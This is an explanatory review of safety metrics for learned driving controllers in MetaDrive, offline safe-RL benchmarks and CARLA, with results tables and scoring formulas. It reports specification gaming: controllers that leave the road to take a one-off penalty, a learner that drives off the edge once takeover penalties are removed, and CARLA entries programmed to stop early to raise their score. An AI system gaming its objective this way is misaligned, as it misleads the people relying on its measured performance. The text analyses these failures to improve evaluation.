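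Ending episodes early can also hinder training. When Zhang et al. tried it with one method, the controller could no longer learn to drive properly, so they let episodes continue.

Leaving the road is often penalized differently from a collision. In Hu and colleagues' reward scheme, the penalty for leaving the lane applies only at the final step, which implies that the episode ends there. A car that leaves its lane therefore incurs a single penalty of 1, whereas a car that stays and scrapes a barrier keeps incurring penalties. One of the controllers they tested often left the lane to avoid a collision. At a sharp left turn, it completed 52% of 50 runs, with an average cost of 0.58. Plain PPO completed every run, but with an average cost of 3.70.

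Peng and his co-authors report a more extreme case. They trained controllers under the supervision of an expert, itself a trained controller, which took over whenever the learner chose an action the expert was unlikely to take. When they removed the penalty for causing these takeovers, the learner drove straight towards the edge of the road in every test and never reached its destination. Its average cost was exactly 1, so leaving the road evidently carried a cost there too. The expert reached its destination in 86% of episodes with an average cost of 1.26, so cost alone would rank it as less safe than the learner.

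### Results for controllers that learn by driving

Li and his co-authors gave three constrained methods a cost limit of 1 and tested them on unseen maps. All three exceeded it, with average costs of 1.71 for CPO, 1.82 for PPO-Lagrangian and 1.90 for a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. Lagrangian SAC reached its destination in 71% of episodes, compared with 48% for PPO-Lagrangian and 21% for CPO. SAC with a fixed penalty arrived in 80% of episodes, but its cost was 3.38.

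Like SB-TRPO, SafeRL-Kit aims for a cost as close to zero as possible. After a million training steps, its five methods were still well short of that:

| Method | How it limits violations | Episodes completed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Layer | Replaces a command with the nearest one that it predicts to be safe | 73% | 12.91 |
| Recovery RL | Hands over to a backup controller when predicted risk is high | 78% | 14.18 |
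| Lagrangian | Adjusts one penalty during training | 74% | 9.23 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | Learns a different penalty for each situation | 68% | 3.29 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | Applies a fixed penalty to predicted cost above the limit | 73% | 4.29 |

The two methods that correct or override commands did worst. Zhang and his co-authors attribute this to the methods' predictions, because Safety Layer uses a crude linear estimate that looks only one step ahead and Recovery RL probably misjudges the risk. The near-perfect filter in Oh and colleagues' experiment used the simulator itself to make predictions.

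Hu and colleagues report a better result, with 91% of episodes completed at an average cost of 1.31. Their method adds a learned check on whether the car will stay out of danger over the next five steps. Its lead over SafeRL-Kit's five methods is hard to interpret. The average success rates and costs they give for those methods are identical to SafeRL-Kit's, so they probably copied the figures instead of running the methods again. Their own training runs lasted up to ten million steps, ten times as long as SafeRL-Kit's, and used different inputs and rewards.

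*SafeDreamer* reports that its agent reached the destination in every episode with a cost of 2.2, while PPO with a penalty reached it in 72% of episodes with a cost of 14.1. However, training and testing used the same road.

### Learning from recorded driving

A controller can also learn offline, from a fixed set of recordings. It does not drive during training, so training causes no new violations. The trained controller then drives in the simulator, so the test is closed-loop even though the training was not.

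The standard recordings come from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Its nine MetaDrive tasks combine three levels of road complexity (easy, medium and hard) with three traffic densities (sparse, mean and dense). The recorded cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model with varying aggressiveness, so the data include both careful and reckless driving. The set for medium roads and mean traffic, for example, holds 1,000 drives of up to 1,000 steps each, with total costs of up to 50.

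Studies that use these tasks report a normalised cost, which is the average total cost per episode divided by the cost limit:

$$\text{normalised cost} = \frac{\text{average total cost}}{d}$$

A value of 1 or less meets the limit. Reward is also rescaled so that 0 is the lowest total recorded for that task and 1 is the highest.

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) follows the benchmark's usual practice of averaging the normalised cost over limits of 10, 20 and 40. This can hide a failure. A controller with an average cost of 12 breaks the limit of 10, but its normalised costs of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3 average to 0.7, so it appears safe.

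Their results cover all nine tasks. CDT takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs. FISOR tries to avoid violations altogether. Their own method, LSPC-O, first learns which recorded actions keep cost low and then looks for reward among similar actions. Each cell gives reward, then normalised cost:

| Roads and traffic | CDT | FISOR | LSPC-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, sparse | 0.17 / 0.23 | 0.38 / 0.15 | 0.71 / 0.46 |
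| Easy, mean | 0.45 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.26 |
| Easy, dense | 0.32 / 0.62 | 0.36 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.37 |
| Medium, sparse | 0.87 / 1.10 | 0.42 / 0.07 | 0.94 / 0.12 |
| Medium, mean | 0.45 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.02 | 0.94 / 0.11 |
| Medium, dense | 0.88 / 2.41 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.93 / 0.01 |
| Hard, sparse | 0.25 / 0.41 | 0.30 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.47 |
| Hard, mean | 0.33 / 0.97 | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.53 / 0.57 |
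| Hard, dense | 0.08 / 0.21 | 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.23 |
| Average | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.36 / 0.08 | 0.72 / 0.29 |

CDT's average cost of 0.80 meets the limit, but its cost exceeds the limit on two tasks, one by a wide margin. Another method, CPQ, had an average cost of only 0.06, but its reward was −0.06, so it accomplished little, like the Doggo that barely moved.

LSPC-O does not depend on the cost limit, so its normalised costs can be converted back into steps of violation. A raw cost of 1 contributes 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 under the three limits, or about 0.058 on average. LSPC-O's overall cost of 0.29 therefore corresponds to about five steps of violation per episode, and its 0.57 on hard roads with mean traffic to about ten. This means a policy that counts as safe here can still crash in every episode.

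Later studies show much the same trade-off. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), three of eight methods had average costs more than twice the limit over the MetaDrive tasks, and the method with the best reward, 0.72, had a cost of 0.62. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), the highest average reward was 0.74, with a cost of 1.24, while the best reward within the limit was 0.69, with a cost of 0.81. CDT's averages of 0.42 and 0.80 reappear in both papers, which suggests that researchers reuse old baseline results.

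*DexDICE* (2026) compares methods for imitating recorded driving. On medium roads with dense traffic, the four methods with rewards of 0.85 or more had costs between 1.77 and 2.03, while the three methods with a cost of 0.05 had rewards of 0.16 or less.

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that their method met the limit on every task they evaluated. The method estimates whether a violation can still be avoided, then trains for reward if it can and for fewer violations otherwise.

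Even normalised costs are not always comparable between papers. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a single limit of 10 for all nine tasks. A controller with five steps of violation per episode would have a normalised cost of 0.5 under that limit, but 0.29 under the three-limit average.

### What a low cost leaves untested

A controller with a low MetaDrive cost and a high completion rate can drive through generated traffic when its inputs show almost exactly where everything is. As in Safety Gym, the controller doesn't have to recognise objects from the standard inputs, although testers can add noise to the range readings. The generated scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists. The other drivers all follow similar rules, so a controller may learn to exploit patterns in their behaviour.

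Like Safety Gym's cost, MetaDrive's does not depend on the force of a collision. It also does not depend on which car was at fault. Hu and colleagues' controller had slightly higher costs than a rival at roundabouts and intersections, partly because other cars ran into it while it waited to give way.

Generated roads are an imperfect substitute for real ones, even inside the simulator. Li and his co-authors tested controllers trained on generated maps in 100 scenes imported from recordings by Waymo, the self-driving car company. Replacing some of the generated training maps with real scenes improved the results, but adding more generated maps did not.

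## CARLA: how infractions become a driving score

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator from 2017. It produces camera and lidar data from towns with traffic lights and changing weather. The towns also have pedestrians and cyclists, which MetaDrive's generated scenes lack. CARLA's public competition, the CARLA Autonomous Driving Leaderboard, combines the distance a car completes with its infractions (recorded collisions and traffic offences) into a single number called the driving score. Safety Gym and MetaDrive instead keep cost separate from reward.

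### A Leaderboard test

A test is a set of fixed routes through city streets, motorways, residential areas and countryside. The car receives a list of points along the route, sometimes hundreds of metres apart, each with a command such as "turn left at the intersection". CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* allow up to eight cameras, two lidars and four radars, plus a satellite positioning receiver, a motion sensor and a speedometer. A separate track also provides a detailed map. Controllers may not read the positions of other road users directly from the simulator, so unlike in the standard Safety Gym and MetaDrive tests, a car can hit a pedestrian because its controller failed to recognise them.

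Along each route, the simulator stages scenarios, which are scripted hazards that begin as the car approaches, such as a parked car pulling out, a door opening into the lane, or an oncoming driver running a red light. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) reports 38 types of scenario in version 2.0 of the Leaderboard and about 100 scenarios on each public route. The 20 public validation routes are all in a simulated town called Town 13 and average 12.4 km, so a car meets a new hazard roughly every 120 m. Version 1.0 was far easier. TransFuser, one of its leading controllers, had a driving score of 66.32 on version 1.0 but only 0.58 on version 2.0 without retraining, according to *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

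The simulator ends a route early if the car strays more than 30 m from it, takes no action for 180 seconds, or runs out of time, or if the controller's software crashes or stops responding. The car keeps the score it had at that point. If another vehicle blocks the car for four minutes during a scenario, the simulator clears the way and records an infraction instead of ending the route.

At the end, the Leaderboard reports the percentage completed, the penalty and the score for each route. It also gives the number of infractions of each type per kilometre over the whole test.

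### Two penalty formulas

The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, $R$, multiplied by a penalty $P$ between 0 and 1. The overall score is the average over all routes. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 use the same routes and scenarios but calculate $P$ differently:

$$P_{2.0} = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j} \qquad\qquad P_{2.1} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type *j*. The values of $p_j$ come from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, and those of $c_j$ from the criteria for version 2.1. The last column shows how a single infraction changes the score under the version 2.1 formula.

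| Infraction | $p_j$ (2.0) | $c_j$ (2.1) | $P_{2.1}$ after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Scenario timeout | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Driving much slower than traffic (worst case) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
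| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Driving off the road has no coefficient. The Leaderboard cancels the credit for that part of the route, so off-road distance earns nothing.

A single infraction costs almost the same under both formulas. The difference appears as infractions accumulate, because version 2.0 multiplies the score by another factor each time, while version 2.1 adds to a denominator. Suppose a car on a 10 km route hits one vehicle in every kilometre it drives and commits no other infraction:

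| Distance driven | Collisions | Score under 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 2 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 3 km | 3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| 5 km | 5 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under version 2.0, the car gets its highest score by parking after 2 km, which earns twelve times as much as finishing the route, whereas under version 2.1 it gets its highest score by finishing.

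### Why the organisers changed the formula

The advantage of stopping early was no curiosity of the arithmetic. Zimmerlin and his co-authors worked out the best stopping point for their own entry to the 2024 competition. If each kilometre of driving multiplies the penalty by a factor *I* on average, the expected score after *k* kilometres of an *L*-kilometre route is

$$100 \cdot \frac{k}{L} \cdot I^{\,k}$$

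This expression peaks at $k = -1/\ln I$, regardless of the route's length. For the car in the example, $I$ is 0.6, so the peak is at 1.96 km. For their own controller, they estimated $I$ at 0.43, which puts the peak at 1.18 km. They programmed the controller to stop after 1.5 km.

That controller was a version of TransFuser++, a neural network that turns camera and lidar data into a planned path and speed. Zimmerlin and colleagues tested it on the validation routes with and without the early stop. It scored 0.96 when it drove as far as it could, completing 69% of the distance, and 5.10 when it stopped early, completing 11%, although its driving had not improved. No leading entry on the official test routes had completed more than 18.1% of the distance, so Zimmerlin and colleagues inferred that all of these entries stopped early, either by design or in effect.

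CARLA's organisers said they introduced version 2.1 in March 2025 because participants had been looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their cars. They describe the new penalty as linear, although only the sum in its denominator is linear. If infractions occur at a steady rate, the score now keeps rising with distance, but more and more slowly, and the second half of the 10 km route adds only 1.4 points.

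They also advise against comparing scores across the two versions. In the example, the same driving earns 0.6 under one formula and 12.5 under the other. No fixed conversion exists, because the gap depends on how many infractions occurred on each route. The older score can be recalculated from the infraction records for every route, but not from the average alone.

Stopping early can still raise the score under version 2.1 if the car has had fewer collisions than usual. Suppose the same car reaches the 3 km mark without a collision. It scores 30 if it parks there, but 16.9 if it drives on and hits seven vehicles in the remaining 7 km, which is its usual rate. Driving on beats parking only if the car finishes with three collisions or fewer. The new formula removes the gain from stopping at a distance chosen in advance, but a controller that can detect its own collisions could still gain by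 choosing when to stop.

### What one number leaves out

Under version 2.1, a car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, while a car that stops at 45% of the route without any infraction scores 45. Most people would call the second car safer, though less useful. Running four stop signs lowers the score as much as hitting one pedestrian.

Because the driving score is averaged over routes, it depends on how collisions are spread across them as well as on how many there are. A car that finishes two routes with ten vehicle collisions on each averages 12.5, while one that finishes the same routes with none on the first and twenty on the second averages 53.3.

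An older comparison shows how far driving score and collision rate can diverge. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) tested several controllers in two towns held out of the training data, using an earlier version of the scoring. LAV v2 had the lowest driving score, 27, while the paper's own controller, TransFuser++, scored 70. Yet LAV v2 hit 0.35 vehicles per kilometre and TransFuser++ hit 0.63. LAV v2 lost its points by running red lights and stop signs. The ranking is reasonable for someone who wants a law-abiding car, but ranking the two controllers by how often they hit other vehicles would reverse their order.

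A published result should therefore report the driving score, the share of the route completed, and collisions per kilometre, counted separately for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects. It should also state what the simulator leaves out of those counts. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, point out that CARLA does not penalise a collision with another vehicle if the tested car is standing still. Unlike MetaDrive's cost, this rule does not penalise a car that is hit while waiting, but it also fails to penalise one that is hit after stopping somewhere dangerous.

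### Normalised scores and short routes

Before the organisers changed the formula, Zimmerlin and his co-authors had proposed a different repair, the normalised driving score. It keeps the coefficients of version 2.0 but applies them to the number of infractions per kilometre instead of the total:

$$\text{normalised score} = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j/k}$$

Here *k* is again the distance driven in kilometres. For the car that hits one vehicle per kilometre, the penalty is 0.6 at any distance, so it scores 12 after 2 km and 60 at the end of the route. Because 60 is a high score for ten crashes, the team multiplied every coefficient by 0.2 in their own results. This lowers the vehicle-collision coefficient from 0.6 to 0.12 and the two scores to 2.4 and 12.

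Unlike the normalised score, the version 2.1 score falls as a route gets longer, even at the same infraction rate. At one vehicle collision per kilometre, a car that finishes a 1 km route scores 58.8 under version 2.1, compared with 12.5 on the 10 km route.

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses 220 routes of about 150 m, each with a single scenario. Each of the 44 scenario types has five routes, in different places and weather. Jia, Yang and colleagues kept the routes short because they were concerned that long ones make scores erratic. For example, if a car completes 90% of a route on each of three attempts but runs zero, one and two red lights respectively, its scores under the version 2.0 formula are 90, 63 and 44.1.

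Besides the driving score, Bench2Drive reports a success rate, the share of routes that the car finishes in time without any infraction. This resembles the share of violation-free episodes in the robot benchmarks, except that the car must also arrive. The success rate counts running a stop sign the same as hitting a pedestrian, but it is easy to interpret, and a car cannot raise it by stopping early.

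Jia and his co-authors also used the benchmark to check scores based on recorded driving, which measure how far a controller's planned path lies from the driver's. UniAD-Base had the smallest error of the controllers they compared, 0.73 m, but succeeded on only 9.5% of the routes when it controlled the car. DriveAdapter had an error of 1.01 m and succeeded on 30.7% of the routes.

Short routes produce much higher scores. Zimmerlin and his co-authors cut the Town 13 validation routes into 400 short ones with one scenario each and left out the penalty for slow driving. The basic version of TransFuser++ scored 85 on these routes. A stronger version, also trained without Town 13, scored 1.08 on the full-length routes when it did not stop early. Most of that difference comes from how the score is calculated over long routes, although a long route also gives a car more chances to get stuck.

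A success rate on single scenarios can also overstate how well a driving program would do on a long route. The best success rate in their Bench2Drive results is 92.27%, achieved by PDM-Lite, a hand-written program that reads the position of every object from the simulator. If each of the 100 scenarios on a long route were an independent test with that chance of success, PDM-Lite would complete about 3 routes in 10,000 without an infraction. Renz and her co-authors likewise warn that Bench2Drive scores are not comparable with Leaderboard scores.

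### Results from 2025 and 2026

Sensor-based controllers such as SimLingo (Renz et al.) and HiP-AD have reached driving scores in the mid-80s on Bench2Drive. SimLingo works from camera images and can describe its decisions in words. Think2Drive, PlanT 2.0 and PDM-Lite get the positions of other road users from the simulator, so their results don't include errors in recognizing those road users.

| Controller | Information used | Driving score | Success rate |
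|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Sensors | 84.21 | 67.27% |
| SimLingo | Sensors | 85.07 | 67.27% |
| HiP-AD | Sensors | 86.77 | 69.09% |
| TransFuser++ with collision warning | Sensors | 86.97 | 71.97% |
| Think2Drive | Simulator's data | 91.85 | 85.41% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Simulator's data | 92.4 | 83.8% |
| PDM-Lite | Simulator's data | 97.02 | 92.27% |

The best sensor-based controller commits an infraction or fails to arrive on more than a quarter of these 150 m drives. The difference between a success rate of 67.3% and one of 71.8% is ten routes, so drawing strong conclusions from the differences among the first four rows would require confidence intervals.

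The collision warning in the fourth row comes from Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*. They trained a small video model to estimate the risk of a crash from the last few seconds of camera images and gave its estimate to TransFuser++ as an extra input. They then tested several versions on the full-length Town 13 routes, with the version 2.1 formula and no deliberate early stopping. Each figure is an average over three runs:

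| Version of TransFuser++ | Collisions per km | Distance completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.65 | 39% | 4.44 |
| Extra training, no warning | 1.73 | 39% | 4.38 |
| Extra training, basic warning | 1.87 | 36% | 4.44 |
| Extra training, improved warning | 1.61 | 42% | 5.07 |
| Trained from scratch, improved warning | 1.58 | 46% | 4.88 |

The released controller had 1.65 collisions per kilometre, which is about one every 600 m, or some 160 in one run through the 20 routes. This rate does not apply to ordinary roads, because the routes stage a hazard every 120 m.

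Koran and colleagues report that the improved warning raised the driving score by 14%. A statistical test pairing results by route gave a p-value of 0.016, so the gain is probably not due to chance. Collisions per kilometre fell by only 2%, so most of the gain must come from fewer infractions of other kinds, more distance covered, or a different distribution of collisions across the routes. The basic warning raised the collision rate by 14% but did not change the score. The controller trained from scratch drove the furthest and had the fewest collisions, slightly fewer than the controller with extra training, but it scored lower than that controller because it broke more of the other rules.

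Counting infractions by type shows differences that the total hides. In a separate count, TransFuser++ hit 1.21 vehicles per kilometre in Town 12, where the official training routes are, and 1.63 in the less familiar Town 13, an increase of about a third. Pedestrian collisions rose more than sixfold, from 0.03 to 0.20 per kilometre.

Some of these crashes stem from perception problems. Zimmerlin and his co-authors report that TransFuser++ moves into the opposite lane to pass roadworks, then stays there once the traffic cones leave the camera's view, even though the lidar still detects them. It also fails to yield to emergency vehicles because it has no rear camera and cannot tell an ambulance from a car by lidar alone.

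### Shortcuts behind a high score

PlanT 2.0 receives a list of nearby objects with their exact positions, so perception errors cannot explain its failures. It learned to drive by imitating PDM-Lite. On Longest6 v2, a set of 36 simpler routes of about 1.5 km, it scored 74.7, slightly higher than PDM-Lite's 73. But it hit pedestrians at a rate of 0.03, while PDM-Lite's rate rounded to 0.00.

Because PlanT 2.0 takes a list of objects as input, Gerstenecker and his co-authors could move, turn or delete one object and see how the planned path changed. They found that the model had learned a fixed response to a row of cones. In one scene, roadworks blocked the car's lane and the model steered around them correctly. When the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, it swerved as if they were still in front. When they removed the cones but left the large warning sign in the lane, it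 planned to drive through the sign.

Other tests exposed similar habits:

- PDM-Lite only starts to overtake when the road is clear, so in the training data a car that is already turned outwards always has a clear road. PlanT 2.0 picked up the pattern. In four scenes with oncoming traffic, it planned to wait while the car pointed straight ahead, but once the researchers had turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees, it planned to drive on into the traffic.
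- In a scenario where a parked car pulls out, it braked before the other car had moved, apparently because it recognised the arrangement of parked cars. When the researchers placed it within 6 m of the parked car, a position it had not seen in training, it planned to drive on at 36 km/h.
- If it started too close to an obstacle, it could not plan a sharper lane change than the ones PDM-Lite had shown it, and its path ran into the obstacle.
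- After a crash it often kept accelerating and hit something else, since its training data contained no crashes. That can even raise the score, because a car that pushes its way free can complete more of the route.

These tests show that the shortcuts exist, but not how often they cause collisions, and some of the tests use only one altered scene. The team accepts that some of the failures may be specific to CARLA's scenarios or to PDM-Lite, though they expect sensor-based controllers trained on the same data to share them. The findings still make a high score weaker evidence of safe driving. CARLA's hazards look much alike from one route to the next, so a controller can score well by recognising the scenario without working out where it has room to drive.

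Training on the test town also affects the score. PlanT 2.0 had a normalised score of 28.6 on the validation routes when its training data included Town 13, and 13.4 when they did not. For TransFuser++, the scores were 4.94 and 2.12. Less varied training data may account for part of the drop in PlanT 2.0, since Town 13 had supplied almost 40% of the data and the team replaced it by repeating samples from other towns. Even so, a Town 13 result means little unless readers are told whether the controller trained there.

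### Can anyone repeat the result?

Zimmerlin and his co-authors submitted identical controllers to the official Leaderboard more than once and got driving scores that differed by more than one point. That is a large difference in a competition where the leading entries scored 6.9 and 5.6, and it is larger than the improvement from 5.2 to 5.6 that they attribute to their method of selecting training data.

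Reproducing someone else's result is harder. In 2023, when version 1 was current, Jaeger and his co-authors submitted the published code of four leading controllers to the Leaderboard, using the released model where they could and retraining it otherwise:

| Controller | Published score | Score on resubmission |
|---|---|---|
| Interfuser (released model) | 76 | 34 |
| TCP (retrained) | 70 | 48 |
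| LAV (released model) | 62 | 25 |
| TransFuser (retrained) | 61 | 55 |

Interfuser reached less than half its published score. LAV's score was low because its software ran out of memory partway through, and the Leaderboard gave the remaining routes a score of zero without reporting an error. For Interfuser and TCP, the gap from the published score was larger than the team would expect from chance. The Leaderboard could rerun the exact software an entrant had submitted, but the code and models researchers released afterwards could differ from it.

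Jaeger and colleagues also note that the version 1 Leaderboard was known to calculate its secondary figures incorrectly, including infractions per kilometre. The sample output in the documentation for the later versions shows a penalty of 0.8 for one red light, whereas the formulas give 0.70 and 0.71. Anyone who reports collisions by type should count them from each route's record and check a few scores by hand.

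Driving scores on Bench2Drive have also changed. Jia et al. first reported 42.91 for DriveAdapter, while Zimmerlin et al. list 64.22 for the same method. A fair comparison requires scores from the same release of the benchmark.

Koran and his co-authors used the public Town 13 routes because the official test server, whose routes are secret, was inactive when they ran their tests. Other researchers can repeat an experiment in full on public routes, but a team can also tune its controller on the same routes used to test it.

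## Choosing the measures and the number of test runs

For each episode, a test records the cost at each step, the distance covered, the collisions, and whether the car or robot reached its goal. The tester has to reduce that record to a few figures, and the choice of figures can determine which controller looks safer.

| Measure | Calculation | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | Total cost divided by the number of episodes | Whether the cost comes from many small violations or a few very bad episodes |
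| Cost rate in training | Total training cost divided by training steps | Swings during training, and how the finished controller behaves |
| Violation rate | Share of episodes with a cost above the limit | Violations that stay under the limit, and the size of any excess |
| Catastrophe rate | Share of episodes with a cost above four times the limit | Any episode below that line, including a brief but violent crash |
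| Collisions per kilometre | Total collisions divided by total distance | Severity, fault and the difficulty of the route |
| Severity | Impact speed or force in each collision | How often collisions happen |
| Near-miss rate | Close approaches per kilometre or per episode | Dangers that the definition of "close" leaves out |

The catastrophe rate comes from *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026). Its name can mislead because, with a limit of 25, a car that scrapes a barrier for 101 steps counts as a catastrophe, while one that hits a pedestrian at full speed for a single step does not.

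### The mean and the distribution

Suppose two controllers each run 100 episodes under a cost limit of 25. The erratic one has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 200 in the other 10. The steady one has a cost of 24 in every episode.

| | Erratic | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 20 | 24 |
| Episodes with any violation | 10% | 100% |
| Violation rate (cost above 25) | 10% | 0% |
| Catastrophe rate (cost above 100) | 10% | 0% |
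| Mean cost of the worst 10 episodes | 200 | 24 |

Both controllers pass on mean cost, and the erratic one looks slightly safer. Which is preferable depends on what a unit of cost represents. The steady controller fails in every episode if any entry into a hazard is unacceptable, but the erratic one is much worse if short contacts do little harm and long ones injure people. Readers need the distribution to judge this, so a report should give at least the shares of episodes with a cost of 0, 1 to 25, 26 to 100, and above 100.

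Real controllers can resemble the erratic one. Tetteh and Fleming tested several methods on a racing task from Safety-Gymnasium. The PID version of PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 23.2, within the limit of 25, but 8.7% of its episodes cost more than 100. On the hardest of their three MetaDrive settings, ordinary PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in 39.2% of episodes and four times the limit in 31.6%, which is about four in five of the episodes that went over.

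Such distributions also make the mean unstable. If each step in violation adds 1 to an episode's cost, one 1,000-step episode spent entirely in violation adds 20 to the mean over 50 episodes. Tetteh and Fleming ran three controllers trained by one method on two sets of 50 racing episodes each. The mean cost was 39.6 on the first set and 22.6 on the second, so the method met the limit only on the second.

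In training, a run whose episode cost alternates between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25. To separate them, Tomilin and colleagues count only the excess over the limit *d*:

$$\text{cumulative violation} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\bigl(C(t) - d,\ 0\bigr)\,dt$$

Here $C(t)$ is the episode cost after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. The alternating run scores 0.5, because for half of training its cost is 25 above the limit. The steady run scores 0. A long, mild excess can still get the same score as a short, extreme one.

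Costs measured late in training cannot replace a test of the finished controller. In the racing task, the mean cost of one group of PPO-Lagrangian controllers rose from 55.8 at the end of training to 108.6 in the test. For another group, trained with different settings, it fell from 20.9 to 10.7. Controllers act partly at random during training, but Tetteh and Fleming switched off the randomness for the test.

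### Severity and near misses

Testers can measure severity by recording the closing speed just before each contact. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a car hits a wall at 10 m/s with four times the energy it would have at 5 m/s.

Speed alone is not an adequate measure of safety for robots near people. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, cites ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work alongside people. The specification separates brief impacts from sustained contact. For brief impacts, it relates speed to limits on force or pressure through the effective mass, the contact area and the stiffness of the body part. A speed acceptable for a blunt, padded tool may therefore be unacceptable for a pointed one.

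Average severity can mislead when the number of collisions changes. Suppose a car has eight collisions at 2 m/s and two at 10 m/s, an average of 3.6 m/s. If an improved controller avoids the eight slower collisions, the average rises to 10 m/s even though nothing has got worse. Reporting how many collisions per kilometre exceed each of several impact speeds avoids this problem.

A graded cost combines the frequency and severity of violations, but its designer must choose how to weigh one against the other. In CRAX's velocity task, the default cost is 1 for any step above the speed limit, and the alternative cost is proportional to the speed above the limit. With a limit of 1.41 m/s, ten steps at 1.51 m/s cost ten times as much as one step at 2.41 m/s under the default rule, but the same under the alternative.

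Near-miss measures look at danger before contact. The best known is time to collision:

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

A car travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m behind one travelling at 10 m/s, has a time to collision of 4 seconds. If the car in front were stationary, the time to collision would be 1.3 seconds. A tester might count every approach in which this time falls below 1.5 seconds, though that threshold is a convention. Close approaches are usually much more common than crashes, so a short test can produce enough of them to compare two controllers.

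The time-to-collision formula assumes that both vehicles keep their speed and direction, so it can't account for a cyclist who is about to swerve. It also fails when the gap is not closing. If one car follows 2 m behind another and both travel at 15 m/s, the time to collision is infinite, although the rear car could not stop in time if the front car braked hard. Time headway, the gap divided by the following car's speed, is only 0.13 seconds in this case, so it can be used to detect the danger.

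Near misses may also be a poor guide to crashes. A controller that brakes late but reliably might have many near misses and no collisions, while one that keeps large gaps to cars but fails to detect some pedestrians might have few near misses and an occasional fatal crash. Anyone using a near-miss measure therefore needs to check that it rises before collisions in the system under test.

Tetteh and Fleming ran such a check on a warning signal from images. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". On average, the score was lower in the 1 to 40 steps before contact (up to 1.6 seconds) than at other times without contact, when a warning signal should have been higher before contact. The score would therefore have been useless as a near-miss measure in that task, even though the description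 sounded right.

### Reading cost together with progress

A controller can keep its violation figures low by barely moving, as the Doggo robot did in Safety Gym, so each figure needs a measure of progress beside it. CARLA's driving score combines violations and progress into one number, so readers can't recover either from it. Violations divided by distance is easier to interpret, but the tester must choose which distance to use.

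Tetteh and Fleming's results for the racing task show how much this matters. They report mean cost, the length of the path driven, and net progress, which is how much closer the car came to its current goal. The last three methods in the table add a reward when CLIP matches the camera image to descriptions of good driving. The last two columns divide cost by each distance, in the simulator's own units:

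| Method | Mean cost | Path driven | Net progress | Cost per unit driven | Cost per unit of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 342.0 | 5.69 | 2.29 | 60 | 149 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.8 | 3.47 | 1.05 | 25 | 82 |
| CPO | 38.9 | 2.23 | 0.53 | 17 | 73 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, image reward | 21.6 | 1.91 | 0.57 | 11 | 38 |
| The same, with an image term in the penalty update | 22.6 | 2.14 | 0.55 | 11 | 41 |
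| The same, with the reward weighted by confidence | 15.7 | 2.31 | 0.40 | 7 | 40 |

The last method has clearly the lowest mean cost, and also the lowest cost per unit of distance driven. Per unit of progress towards the goal, it is level with the two methods above it, because it drove further than they did but didn't get as close to the goal. None of the controllers finished even the first of the route's seven stages, so the table compares only unsuccessful runs. When a task has a destination, it is usually better to divide by progress than by distance driven, since a car can add distance by driving in circles.

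Rates per kilometre should be calculated by dividing total violations by total distance across all routes. Suppose a car crashes after 10 m on one route and then drives 10 km without a crash on another. Its rates on the two routes are 100 and 0 collisions per kilometre, which average 50. But it had only one collision in 10.01 km, or about 0.1 per kilometre. Averaging the two rates gives the 10 m drive as much weight as the 10 km one.

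For tasks with a clear end, the tester can report violations among completed episodes. This answers a useful question: when the robot does its job, how often does it do so safely? Like OopsieVerse's share of undamaged completions, though, it leaves out failed attempts. A table of four counts includes them, as in this invented example of 100 episodes:

| | No violation | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|
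| Completed | 72 | 8 |
| Not completed | 5 | 15 |

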